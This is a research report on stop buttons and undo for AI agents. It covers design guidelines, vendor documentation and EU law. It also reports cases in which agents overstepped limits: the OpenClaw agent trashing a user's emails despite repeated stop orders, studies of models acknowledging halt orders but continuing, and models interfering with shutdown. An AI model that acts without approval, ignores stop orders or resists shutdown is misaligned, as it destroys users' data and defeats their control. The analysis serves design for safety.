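Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, comes closer to naming a stop control. It lists 12 principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, and eight of the guidelines in the 2019 paper, which Horvitz co-wrote, correspond to these principles. Principle 6 recommends "efficient direct invocation and termination" because a system unsure of the user's goals will sometimes start a service at the wrong moment. The 2019 list replaces "termination" with the milder "dismissal".

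Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. A user who didn't want help could say "go away", and LookOut's animated character would nod and disappear. Stopping was easy because little was under way, and a wrong guess left almost nothing to undo because the user edited and saved the draft.

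LookOut's choice between acting and waiting followed a calculation that also applies to file agents. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action. Let *B* be the user's gain when the agent acts on a real wish instead of waiting, and *C* the user's loss when it acts without one. The expected gain from acting is *p* × *B*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. It follows from Horvitz's equations that the two are equal at the threshold

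*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

and that the agent should act only when *p* is above it. Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete some old installation files. With invented values of 0.2 for *B* and 0.8 for *C*, it should be more than 80% sure before it goes ahead. If a reliable undo reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to 0.2, the threshold falls to 50%.

A good undo can thus justify fewer approval prompts, which would please users who tire of constant questions. But this works only if users notice mistakes while they can still undo them. Horvitz's Principle 8 recommends that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly, partly to avoid "costly undoing or backtracking".

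### Nielsen's emergency exit

The clearest early support for both controls comes from general usability advice unrelated to AI. Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich published a list of usability principles in 1990 that included "clearly marked exits". Nielsen revised the list in 1994, and he writes in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (2023) that it has not changed since. The third heuristic is "user control and freedom". Müller-Birn (2023), in the lecture *Heuristic Evaluation*, quotes an older wording, which recommends a "clearly marked emergency exit" for people who have chosen a function by mistake and adds, "Support undo and redo."

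The revision had some evidence behind it. Nielsen (1994), in *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics*, took 249 usability problems from 11 earlier projects and rated how well each of 101 published heuristics explained each problem. A statistical analysis then showed which heuristics tended to explain the same problems. One cluster became "user control and freedom". The closer a heuristic's loading is to 1, the more strongly it belongs to the cluster:

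| Heuristic | Loading |
|---|---|
| Support undo and redo | 0.89 |
| Provide an obvious way to undo actions | 0.86 |
| Make actions reversible | 0.75 |
| Allow users to undo earlier commands | 0.64 |
| Mark exits clearly | 0.52 |
| Allow users to reorder or cancel tasks | 0.45 |

Undo is thus more central to the heuristic than canceling a task. The numbers are rough, since Nielsen rated everything alone and warned against relying on fine distinctions. The cluster accounts for only 4.6% of the variation in the ratings, although the strongest cluster accounts for just 6.1%.

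The older wording says users should be able to leave an unwanted state "without having to go through an extended dialog", a condition that suits AI agents well. Someone who has to type objections into a chat while an agent deletes their email has no such exit. Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab, extends Nielsen's advice on exits to AI agents. Nielsen (2025), in *Slow AI*, recommends checkpoints for agents that run for hours or days.

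The heuristic was a response to people's own slips, such as choosing the wrong menu item, which they tend to notice quickly. An agent may make a mistake that the user discovers days later in a folder they rarely open.

Nielsen's heuristic may help explain why the 2019 list has no stop button. Amershi and colleagues removed concepts that were not specific to AI, and designers had by then regarded exits and undo as basic good practice for decades. This is a guess, because the paper does not list everything the team removed. If it is right, the 18 guidelines were meant to add to the older advice, and a designer of file agents needs both.

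## What do newer guidelines and laws say about stopping and reversing agents?

Guidance written for agents usually recommends a way to interrupt them, which the 2019 guidelines did not. It covers undo much less often. Apple gives app developers an optional way to offer undo, but two research frameworks from 2026 don't include it. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop control only for systems it classes as high-risk, which normally excludes an assistant that tidies files.

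### Principles from SAP and Carnegie Mellon

The clearest support for a stop button comes from the business software company SAP. In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) propose eight principles for workplace agents. The first is that a human is always in control, and they conclude from it that users need to be able to stop or pause an agent at any time.

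In a 60-minute workshop, people familiar with agents listed what they expected from a good one, and the researchers combined the results with seven publications. Participants in a paper survey then ranked the principles and marked the specific criteria they required. In twelve interviews, professionals discussed the reasons behind such rankings.

Human control ranked highest in the survey, with 65% of respondents placing it among their three most important principles. 86% wanted a human to have ultimate authority and be able to "intervene, override, or disengage the agent", and 95% wanted a human to confirm critical business decisions before an agent makes them. Interviewees' examples of such decisions included choosing a supplier, spending above a set limit, and anything that affects employees.

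The 86% is weaker evidence for a stop button than it looks, because the criterion combined three controls and someone who only wanted to override an agent's decisions may have marked it. None of the criteria was about undo, so the survey didn't measure how many people wanted it. Paimann and colleagues acknowledge that their workshop participants were few and self-selected.

Another of their criteria would let agents work alone only on tasks that are low-impact, time-consuming or manual. An agent tidying a folder could delete the wrong one, so even a task that seems to meet this criterion can do serious damage. According to 9to5Mac, users in a study by Apple researchers similarly didn't want to manage every step, but wanted more control over actions with real consequences, such as purchases.

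In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived 14 principles from 106 papers published since 2019, which they found in the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing publications. One principle, "Negotiate Shared Control", recommends that users always have an explicit way to override an agent or adjust how much initiative it takes. The researchers suggest checking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what an agent does. This check would be a reasonable first test of a stop button.

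Three of the principles cover what to do when things go wrong, but none mentions undo. The closest is "Support Shared Repair", under which the user and agent share the work of recovering from a misunderstanding. It is based mainly on a study of how people and chatbots should adapt to each other's phrasing. This may help a user explain to an agent that it misfiled an invoice, but it won't restore a deleted file.

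The gap may be partly due to the search, which required the word "agent" in every paper's title and so would exclude most research on undo in text editors or file systems. Cohoon used the older usability advice on exits to argue for both a stop button for agents and version control for code.

Zhu and colleagues also had three evaluators rate nine products against the principles on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and Claude Code +0.43. These averages cover everything from an agent's tone to its memory, so they are weak evidence of whether either product stops when told to.

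### Off switches and settings at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's *UX design for agents* is the company's general advice on designing agents, and its contributors include Saleema Amershi, the first author of the 2019 guidelines. It recommends that people control when an agent is on or off and can always see what it is doing, and that agents running in the background come with a place to view and control their actions. Such a place would help with the background commands and scheduled tasks that a visible stop button can miss, but "control" could mean anything from ending a task to changing a preference. Microsoft refers to "deep user research" but publishes no figures.

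Microsoft recommends "recoverability" for agents in its office software, meaning that users can regenerate, revise or edit a response without restarting. That works for a draft report but does much less for someone whose files are in the wrong folders, because a new response doesn't move them back. Microsoft's *When AI joins the team* adds that agents should require human confirmation for high-impact actions.

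Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview in which an agent organizes files or sends emails from its own workspace, using its own account. By default, an agent needs the user's permission to use six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow".

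This standing setting is a global control in the sense of the 2019 guidelines, but a coarse one. Each option applies to all six folders, and access includes both reading and writing. With this setting, a user can't let an agent sort Downloads while keeping it out of Pictures.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) adds that users can authorize, monitor and take over an agent's actions in the workspace. Microsoft also wants agents to keep logs and every agent action to be distinguishable from the user's own. An undo would need that information to reverse the agent's actions without also reversing the user's, but neither the feature description nor the principles behind it include an undo.

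*Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's People + AI Guidebook, gives general advice for AI features such as recommendations. It recommends letting users turn the AI off, edit its output, do the task by hand, or reset the model to its non-personalized default. A reset changes later suggestions but doesn't reverse anything an agent has already done. The guidebook draws partly on dozens of internal Google studies whose details are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well the advice works.

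In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, Google says users can take control of the live browser, but acknowledges that they "may not be able to stop Gemini" if a scheduled action runs while they are offline. Google advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, but leaves users to enforce that limit themselves.

### Apple's optional undo

Apple's developer tools come closest to providing undo for agents. Apps use the App Intents framework to offer their actions to Siri and other parts of the system. According to Apple's *App Intents updates*, developers have been able to mark an action as undoable and supply a way to reverse it since June 2026. They can also have an app clean up after a cancellation, and the app can tell whether someone canceled the action or it timed out. A third addition lets apps ask for confirmation before destructive actions on shared or public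 items.

All three are optional, so each developer decides which to support. If Siri moves files in one app and edits a note in another, the user might be able to undo only one of the changes.

Apple's *Undo and redo*, part of its general design guidance, covers more of how such a control should behave. It recommends telling people what an undo will reverse, showing them the result, allowing many steps back, and considering a way to revert a whole batch of related changes at once. Apple's reason is that people may not remember which of their actions they are about to undo. The problem is probably worse with an agent, since the user didn't perform the actions and may not have watched them. However, the guidance is for people's own edits and cites no tests with agents.

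In a question titled *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked Apple how to stop a model from carrying out irreversible actions on its own and what happens when a task only partly completes. An Apple engineer suggested asking in a different forum. Apple may still have an answer, and its documentation already describes a way for an app to request confirmation.

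### Six interface patterns in 22 systems

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, looked at what existing products offer. They examined 22 agent systems, including Claude Code, Cursor, Manus and Operator, by reading papers, watching demonstrations and trying the systems where they could. They collected screenshots of the controls, grouped them by function, and arrived at six patterns:

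| Pattern | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow the agent's steps as they happen or afterward |
| Control transfer | Pause or stop the agent, or take over the work |
| Watch mode | Supervise the agent directly in sensitive places, such as a bank's website, while it records less |
| Customizable rules | Decide how the agent carries out consequential actions and when it must ask for approval |
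| Editable memory | Inspect, change or delete what the agent has stored about them |
| Sandboxes | See that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and whether the isolation is holding |

Stopping is one of the patterns, but undo comes up only as an unsolved part of control transfer. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish the current step, and how designers should provide a safe rollback. They don't answer, and the right choice may depend on the step. Finishing the renaming of one file takes a moment and leaves the folder tidy, but a command that is deleting thousands of files should abort at once because the user pressed stop to prevent further deletions.

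They argue that governments should regulate these interfaces. Laws already require marketing emails to include a way to unsubscribe and websites to offer privacy choices. Companies have commercial reasons to give agents good controls, but without a rule they could remove a control for convenience, under market pressure, or because a user experiment favored a version without it. Requiring a control would also force changes to the underlying software, because a pause button works only if the software can pause.

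The last step of that argument is the weakest, because a company could add a stop button that ends only the visible task. Feng and colleagues partly anticipate this by recommending that independent evaluators check whether each required control works as expected. They also want regulators to test rules on users first, and they cite earlier attempts to regulate manipulative designs under EU privacy law.

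They would start with the controls that companies have the least reason to provide. An ordinary stop button would be a low priority, because customers want one and can see whether it is there. A stop button that also halts background commands and scheduled tasks would rank higher, because customers may not notice it is missing until they need it.

The review shows that designers have built these patterns, but not how well they work, because the researchers didn't test them with users. It also doesn't report how many of the 22 systems offer each pattern.

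### Controls that only the builder can use

*The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) argues that a control shouldn't count if the person who needs it can't use it. Ouilhet Olmos audited Alicia, a personal agent he had built and used since January 2026. For each way to correct or limit the agent, he asked whether an ordinary participant could use it or only someone with a builder's access.

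The only control that clearly passed was the one that lets Alicia draft an email freely but requires explicit confirmation before sending it. Ouilhet Olmos could correct Alicia's stored material, but only by editing files by hand. General controls for withdrawing permissions and recovering from actions were still proposals. He concludes that Alicia had seemed easier to challenge than it was because he was both its builder and its user.

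This is one person's account of one agent, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. The test is still useful because some familiar remedies fail it. A programmer can use Git to reverse an agent's edits, but Git is little help to someone who has never opened a terminal. The person affected may also not be the one using the agent. When the family photographs were lost, the desktop belonged to the user's wife, and a stop button in the user's app would have been no use to her.

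### The EU's stop-button rule

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a machine, it might mean that nothing is moving. For a file agent, it could mean that no file is half-written, or that the folder is back to how it was before the job began. Only the second meaning would involve undo. The article also gives the stop control to the person overseeing the system, who may not be the person it affects. For example, when an employer uses AI to screen applicants, the stop button is for the employer's staff.

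High-risk systems include AI used for safety in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. Organizing someone's downloads isn't on the list, so an ordinary file assistant falls outside Article 14.

The same assistant could come under the rule if a company sold it for sorting job applications into "interview" and "reject" folders, because evaluating candidates is a listed use. Filing the same applications by date would probably be exempt, because the Act excludes narrow procedural tasks, and its introductory text gives classifying incoming documents as an example. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. An employer who uses a general assistant for a high-risk purpose that its maker didn't intend can take on the maker's duties.

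The 2024 text applies these requirements from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. If the postponement became law before August 2026, as the Commission intended, the stop-button rule doesn't bind anyone yet. Otherwise, it already applies to the listed uses. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary file assistant in either case.

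### Does any law require undo?

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system. For example, a bank employee can reverse the system's rejection of a loan application by approving the loan. The wording could arguably extend to an agent's file changes, but it doesn't require the system to keep old versions, and nobody could reverse a deletion without them.

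The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more concrete about recovery. Article 32 says organizations should, where appropriate, be able to restore access to personal data in a timely manner after a physical or technical incident. That ability would help a company whose agent deleted its customer records. But a backup run by the IT department would meet this requirement, so companies don't have to give employees an undo button. The GDPR also doesn't apply to people managing their own files at home.

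The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines are a technical standard that accessibility rules in the EU and the United States draw on. Criterion 3.3.4 covers web pages where users change or delete their stored data. A page can meet it by making the submission reversible, by checking the input for errors and letting the user correct them, or by letting the user review and confirm the submission first. An approval prompt could therefore meet the criterion without undo. The criterion is about what users submit themselves, so it applies only loosely to an agent acting on its own.

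None of these rules gives the user of an ordinary file assistant a right to undo what it did.

### The guidance compared

In this table, "not named" means that a source doesn't recommend the control, although it may be compatible with one.

| Source | Stop | Undo | Settings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimann and colleagues | Stop or pause at any time | Not named | Add or remove specialized agents | Seven publications, small workshop, survey, 12 interviews |
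| Zhu and colleagues | Override at any point | Not named | Adjustable initiative | 106 papers; three evaluators, nine products |
| Feng and colleagues | Pause, stop or take over | Open question | Custom rules, editable memory | Review of 22 systems, no user tests |
| Ouilhet Olmos | Not named | Recovery controls proposed | Withdrawal of permissions proposed | One agent, audited by its builder |
| Microsoft, general advice | On/off control | Not named | Preferences, tools and connections | Internal research, no figures |
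| Microsoft, Windows preview | Off switch for the feature | Not named | Folder access for each agent | Product description |
| Google, AI guidebook | Turn the AI off | Resets the model, not its actions | Preferences and data collection | Partly unpublished studies |
| Apple, App Intents | Optional cleanup after canceling | Optional for each action | Not named | Developer documentation |
| Apple, general undo advice | Not named | Many steps or a whole batch | Not named | None cited; not written for agents |
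| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required for high-risk systems | Can "reverse the output"; no saved versions required | Not named | Binding law, once it applies |

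## What happens when a user tells an agent to stop?

A typed "stop" ends an agent's work only if the harness recognizes the message as a command or the model acts on it. In a case from February 2026, three typed orders to stop had no effect, and the user had to end the program at the computer running it.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini and sent it instructions over WhatsApp. The agent had handled a small "toy inbox" of unimportant mail for weeks without trouble, so she gave it access to her real one. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

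The real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the conversation to make room. Yue believes the condensed version left out her instruction not to act. The agent began clearing the inbox.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. One of its commands included the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", and at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything". The agent carried on, with a comment that included "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". That didn't work either, so she ran to the Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed all the processes there.

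Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Landymore in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. This reply is poor evidence that the agent had kept the instruction, because her question mentioned it and a model can write a fitting apology from the question alone. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) adds that the agent may have gone back to working as it had on the toy inbox. Losing the instruction could have caused that, so the two explanations are compatible.

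### How context compaction loses an instruction

A language model has no memory between calls, so each time the harness sends it the conversation so far, including the text of the emails or files the agent has read. The model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and this limit is called its context window. When the conversation gets close to the limit, the harness typically has a model write a summary and from then on sends the summary in place of the original, a process called context compaction.

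Compaction often starts when the context fills a fixed share of the window. With a 128,000-token window and an 80% trigger, it starts at about 102,000 tokens. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), agents may also compact earlier because of "context rot", in which a model's work gets worse as its input grows. A small inbox may never reach the trigger, so Yue's weeks of success with one were little evidence of what would happen in a large one.

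A summary meant to keep a job going will mostly cover the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. "Clean up the inbox" is a goal, so the summary will probably keep it. "Don't delete anything yet" is easier to leave out, and the agent can keep working without it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but the user had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 afterward.

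The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from 20 random starting points, each combined with five ways of saying "continue".

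How often compaction drops a rule depends on the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted one instruction into each of many long conversations, most of them stitched together from shorter ones, and the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept around 81% of users' constraints. The real sessions are probably the better guide to ordinary use. But even there, instructions about what not to do or touch, including those that protect a user's files, were among the most likely to disappear. The summaries lost 36.8% of them, compared with 6.2% of requests for features.

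Compaction does little harm if the summary keeps the user's rules. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included those limits, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out. A harness can therefore reduce the risk by storing the rules separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model pick out these rules from the user's messages and attach them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the rules. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, and Yue's agent added her rule to it after the incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. A rule in a file is still text that the model may fail to follow, as it did in those 13 sessions.

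### Were the emails gone for good?

Accounts differ on what happened to Yue's emails. Wang and colleagues write in their incident taxonomy that the agent had "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 by the time she stopped it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, mentions hundreds of deleted emails and data loss. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent started wiping the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

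Landymore quotes the agent as saying it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", which fits the word "trash" in the command on Yue's screenshot. The commands also show that she was using Gmail, where users can restore a deleted message from the Trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. Archiving only removes a message from the inbox. Unless the agent also emptied the Trash, which none of these accounts mentions, Yue could probably have recovered her mail, and "irreversibly" is wrong.

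### Why typing "stop" may not work

Tom's Hardware reports that after the incident, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in "stop" command. If she had sent that one word, the harness should have ended the run without involving the model. Her longer messages apparently reached the agent as ordinary conversation.

The developers soon made the control accept more wordings. According to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, and allowed for trailing exclamation marks. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three orders Yue typed. But the phrase must be the whole message. "Please do not do that" is not on the list, and "Stop, those are my tax emails" would probably go to the model again instead of triggering the control.

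By default, OpenClaw passes any other message to the model at the next "model boundary", when the harness calls the model again. An objection may therefore have to wait for the current command to finish, as in Claude Code. The model's response to it then also depends on the task and the rest of the conversation.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An order to halt appeared in the conversation while they were checking a server's disk space, memory and load. They acknowledged the order in all 20 trials but did not stop in any of them. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, which was most of the remaining job, and often mentioned the order only in their final summary.

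When Munirathinam put the order to stop in a command's output instead, the two models neither acknowledged nor obeyed it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 such trials. So whether a stop request works depends on the model, and most users can't test this themselves.

A further experiment compared telling the model to stop with having the harness enforce the stop. Across six models, an order in a tool's output stopped 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100. When the harness checked for the order and ended the loop, all 120 runs stopped, which mainly confirmed that the code worked. Munirathinam points out that this result was guaranteed by the design, because a model can't request another action once the harness has stopped calling it.

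These figures probably understate how well current models obey their users. Text in a tool's output can come from an attacker, so a model has good reason not to treat it as an order. The tasks were also harmless, and finishing a disk check does less damage than finishing a deletion. But agents can also fail to follow messages from users. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on websites where the user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway, and found that agents often continued with outdated assumptions. In other experiments, models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task.

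A stop in the harness or the operating system works without the model's cooperation, even if the model has lost its instructions or misread the message. Munirathinam's experimental results therefore support a stop control separate from the chat more strongly than news reports of incidents could.

### What a stop has to reach

Even a stop that bypasses the model has to reach several layers of software, and it can fail at any of them:

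| Layer | What the stop has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Get the user's command to the harness | The wording doesn't match, or the harness rejects the sender |
| Text generation | Cut off the model's reply | A tool call from an earlier reply is still running |
| Running tool call | Cancel the call | The harness waits for the call to finish, and the call covers thousands of files |
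| Child processes | End every program the call has started | A program has detached itself and keeps running |
| Helper agents | Cancel each helper and its own work | The harness has lost track of a helper |
| Queued and scheduled tasks | Clear the queue and turn off the schedule | A waiting message or a timer starts the work again |
| Remote services | Ask the service to cancel | The service has already accepted the request |

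A stop command can fail to take effect. OpenClaw drops commands from senders who aren't on its approved list, according to the technical guide site All Things How. An issue of the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for a bug that made "/stop" do nothing while a compaction the user had requested was running.

When a user tells an agent to stop, the harness or the operating system has to end any running command, along with any programs it has started. Cutting off the model's text is the least useful part of a stop, because text alone doesn't change any files. The comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" suggests that Yue's agent had put a loop inside a single command. If so, the loop could keep running without further output from the model, and a harness that checked for a stop only between tool calls would have checked too late.

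An agent can agree to stop and still run queued actions, leaving the user to believe wrongly that it has stopped. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts it as a failure if an agent acknowledges a pause but keeps calling tools, or runs a queued action before pausing.

No local control can recall a request that a remote service has already accepted. If an agent asks a mail service to move 500 messages to the trash in one request, ending the agent a moment later won't bring them back. Where the agent runs also matters. Yue was able to stop her agent by running to her Mac mini because the agent was on that machine. Doing the same would not have ended a Claude Cowork session, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

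### How OpenClaw and GoClaw implement stop

OpenClaw now covers most of these layers. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, sending "/stop" in a chat ends that session's work, clears its queues and cancels its helper agents, including any that other helpers started. If some cancellations fail, OpenClaw reports an error with the number of helpers that did and didn't stop. This is useful because a user who sees only "stopped" has no reason to look for whatever is still running.

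However, commands that the agent deliberately started in the background continue after a stop. OpenClaw advises the user to end one by asking the agent to run a kill command with the right session number. The user then depends on the model again to end the kind of process that is hardest to see.

A user can also end the Gateway, the program that runs OpenClaw's agents. This is the closest official equivalent to what Yue did at her Mac mini, but OpenClaw can resume the interrupted helpers after a restart. Helpers that the user explicitly stopped stay stopped. Anyone who ends the Gateway in an emergency should therefore check which helpers resume when it restarts.

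OpenClaw also has an "interrupt" setting, which makes any new message end the current run and start a new one. This would suit people who don't want to memorize stop phrases, but an ordinary follow-up question would also end the run. The new run starts with the user's message, so the model still has to interpret it.

GoClaw, another agent that people can control through chat apps, uses a similar emergency phrase. According to GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the default is "STOP", and users can add others, such as "CANCEL" or "HALT". The phrases work in the web interface, Telegram, WhatsApp and the terminal. Users can turn the feature off, but GoClaw advises against it. GoClaw also lists network requests already sent as a limitation of the feature. In Claude Code, users can press Esc to stop the agent, so they don't need a specific phrase.

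These descriptions come from the products' own documentation, not from tests of how the products behave. The compaction bug shows that actual behavior can differ from what is documented.

### Abort now, finish the step, or return to a safe state

People can also mean different things by "stop". Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 photos from a laptop to an external drive. The move program copies each photo to the drive and then deletes the original from the laptop. The user presses stop while the program is copying photo 601:

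| Meaning of "stop" | On the external drive | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Abort now | 600 photos and part of another | 400 photos |
| Finish the step | 601 photos | 399 photos |
| Return to a safe state, here the original one | No photos | 1,000 photos |

Aborting at once is the fastest choice and puts the fewest further files at risk. It leaves a damaged copy of photo 601 on the drive, but the original is still on the laptop. The user might later see the file name on both disks, assume the copies are identical and delete the good one.

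Finishing the current step before stopping avoids leaving a damaged copy, and for one photo it takes only a moment. But the result depends on what counts as a step. If the agent moves each photo with a separate tool call, the work ends after photo 601. If it moves the whole folder in one call, finishing that call moves all 1,000 photos, so the stop has no effect. Users can't tell from the button which case applies, so designers who make "stop" mean "finish the current step" should define a step as one file rather than one tool call.

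Many users would like the program to restore the original state, but that combines stop with undo. The program would have to copy 600 photos back, which could take about as long as the move had taken so far and could fail if someone unplugs the drive. A user who pressed stop to free up the laptop for a video call would also be annoyed to see another 600 transfers begin.

Reaching a safe state can require much less. The EU's AI Act doesn't define "safe state", but Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt signals is more specific. Under it, the agent should complete only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state, then report what it has done and why it stopped. In the photo example, that could mean removing the partial copy of photo 601 and telling the user that 600 photos are on the drive and 400 on the laptop. The user can then decide whether to continue or go back.

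Deletions should abort at once, but moves and edits can justify a short delay for cleanup. The harness should enforce a time limit on this cleanup, because a program that hangs during it could otherwise keep the stop from ever taking effect.

### What a two-second reaction costs

Even a perfect stop button has to wait for a person to press it. The number of files lost in the meantime is roughly

files lost = files per second × (seconds to notice and react + seconds for the stop to take effect)

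In the September 2026 incident, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Even with a stop that worked instantly, a user who reacted in two seconds would have lost more than 900 files, and one who took ten seconds to read the screen and work out what was happening would have lost about 4,700. Yue spent about three minutes trying to stop her agent by text. An agent deleting 466 files a second would have deleted all 48,000 before she typed her last message.

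Her emails were disappearing much more slowly. If the agent moved 200 of them to the trash at an even pace between 6:00 and 6:03, it removed about one a second, and a stop that worked at 6:01 would have saved roughly two-thirds of them. The actual timing is uncertain, but a stop can be very useful when an agent works slowly enough for a person to follow.

How many files an agent changes before the user can stop it depends largely on how it does the job. If it makes a separate tool call for each file and the model takes four seconds to choose the next one, the agent changes at most one file in the two seconds the user takes to react. If it writes a single command that loops over the folder, it can change hundreds in that time. The two methods may look identical to the user, who typed the same request.

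Two seconds is also optimistic, because it assumes that the user is watching and recognizes the mistake at once. A user who is at lunch may not react for an hour. A stop protects the files that the agent hasn't changed yet, if it reaches everything still running. When a command can do its damage in under two seconds, the user has to rely on a limit that blocks it or a copy saved before it runs.

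## Which agent actions can be undone?

Undo usually needs a copy saved before the action ran, but a copy isn't always enough. If an agent emails a private spreadsheet to the wrong client, the user still has the spreadsheet but can't undo the disclosure. Restoring a saved copy can also destroy work that someone did after the agent's mistake.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly what an agent changed:

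- **Saved state:** the earlier state exists in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- **Authority:** the user can already write that state back without another person's help.
- **No outside effect:** nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Five common actions meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Action | Saved state | Authority | No outside effect |
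|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | Yes, if the harness logs the old name | Yes, in the user's own folders | Usually, unless someone or some program needed the old name |
| Overwrite a file | Only if a copy of the old contents exists | Yes, for the user's own files | Usually, in a private folder |
| Delete a file | Only if the file is in the recycle bin or a backup | Yes from the bin, but an office backup may need the IT department | Usually, in a private folder |
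| Change who can open a file | Yes, if the harness logs the old setting | Yes, unless the change locked the user out | Only if nobody opened the file in the meantime |
| Send an email | Yes, the user's own mailbox shows what it held before | No, the message is in someone else's mailbox | No, once the message arrives |

A rename is the easiest to reverse because the earlier state is only a name, and the agent's tool call already contains it.

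It is harder to judge whether sharing can be undone. If an agent makes a folder of tax returns public for an hour, the user can make it private again with one click, and the settings will look exactly as they did before. But someone may have downloaded the returns in the meantime, and the user may have no way to find out.

A detailed log doesn't guarantee that an action can be undone either. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a log can contain the earlier state without giving anyone the authority to restore it.

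### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The examples below come from tools for databases and for Git:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Viewing the changes picked for the next saved version | 333 |
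| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state, which nobody outside has seen | Saving a version in Git | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost and an acceptable result | Creating a database table | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes picked for the next version | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Running a command that changes database records | 115 |

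If a tool call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. For example, a call that edits a private file and also posts it publicly is R4. Any tool the system doesn't recognize is also R4. The classes apply only when a call does what the agent requested, so they don't cover a faulty tool that deletes the wrong folder.

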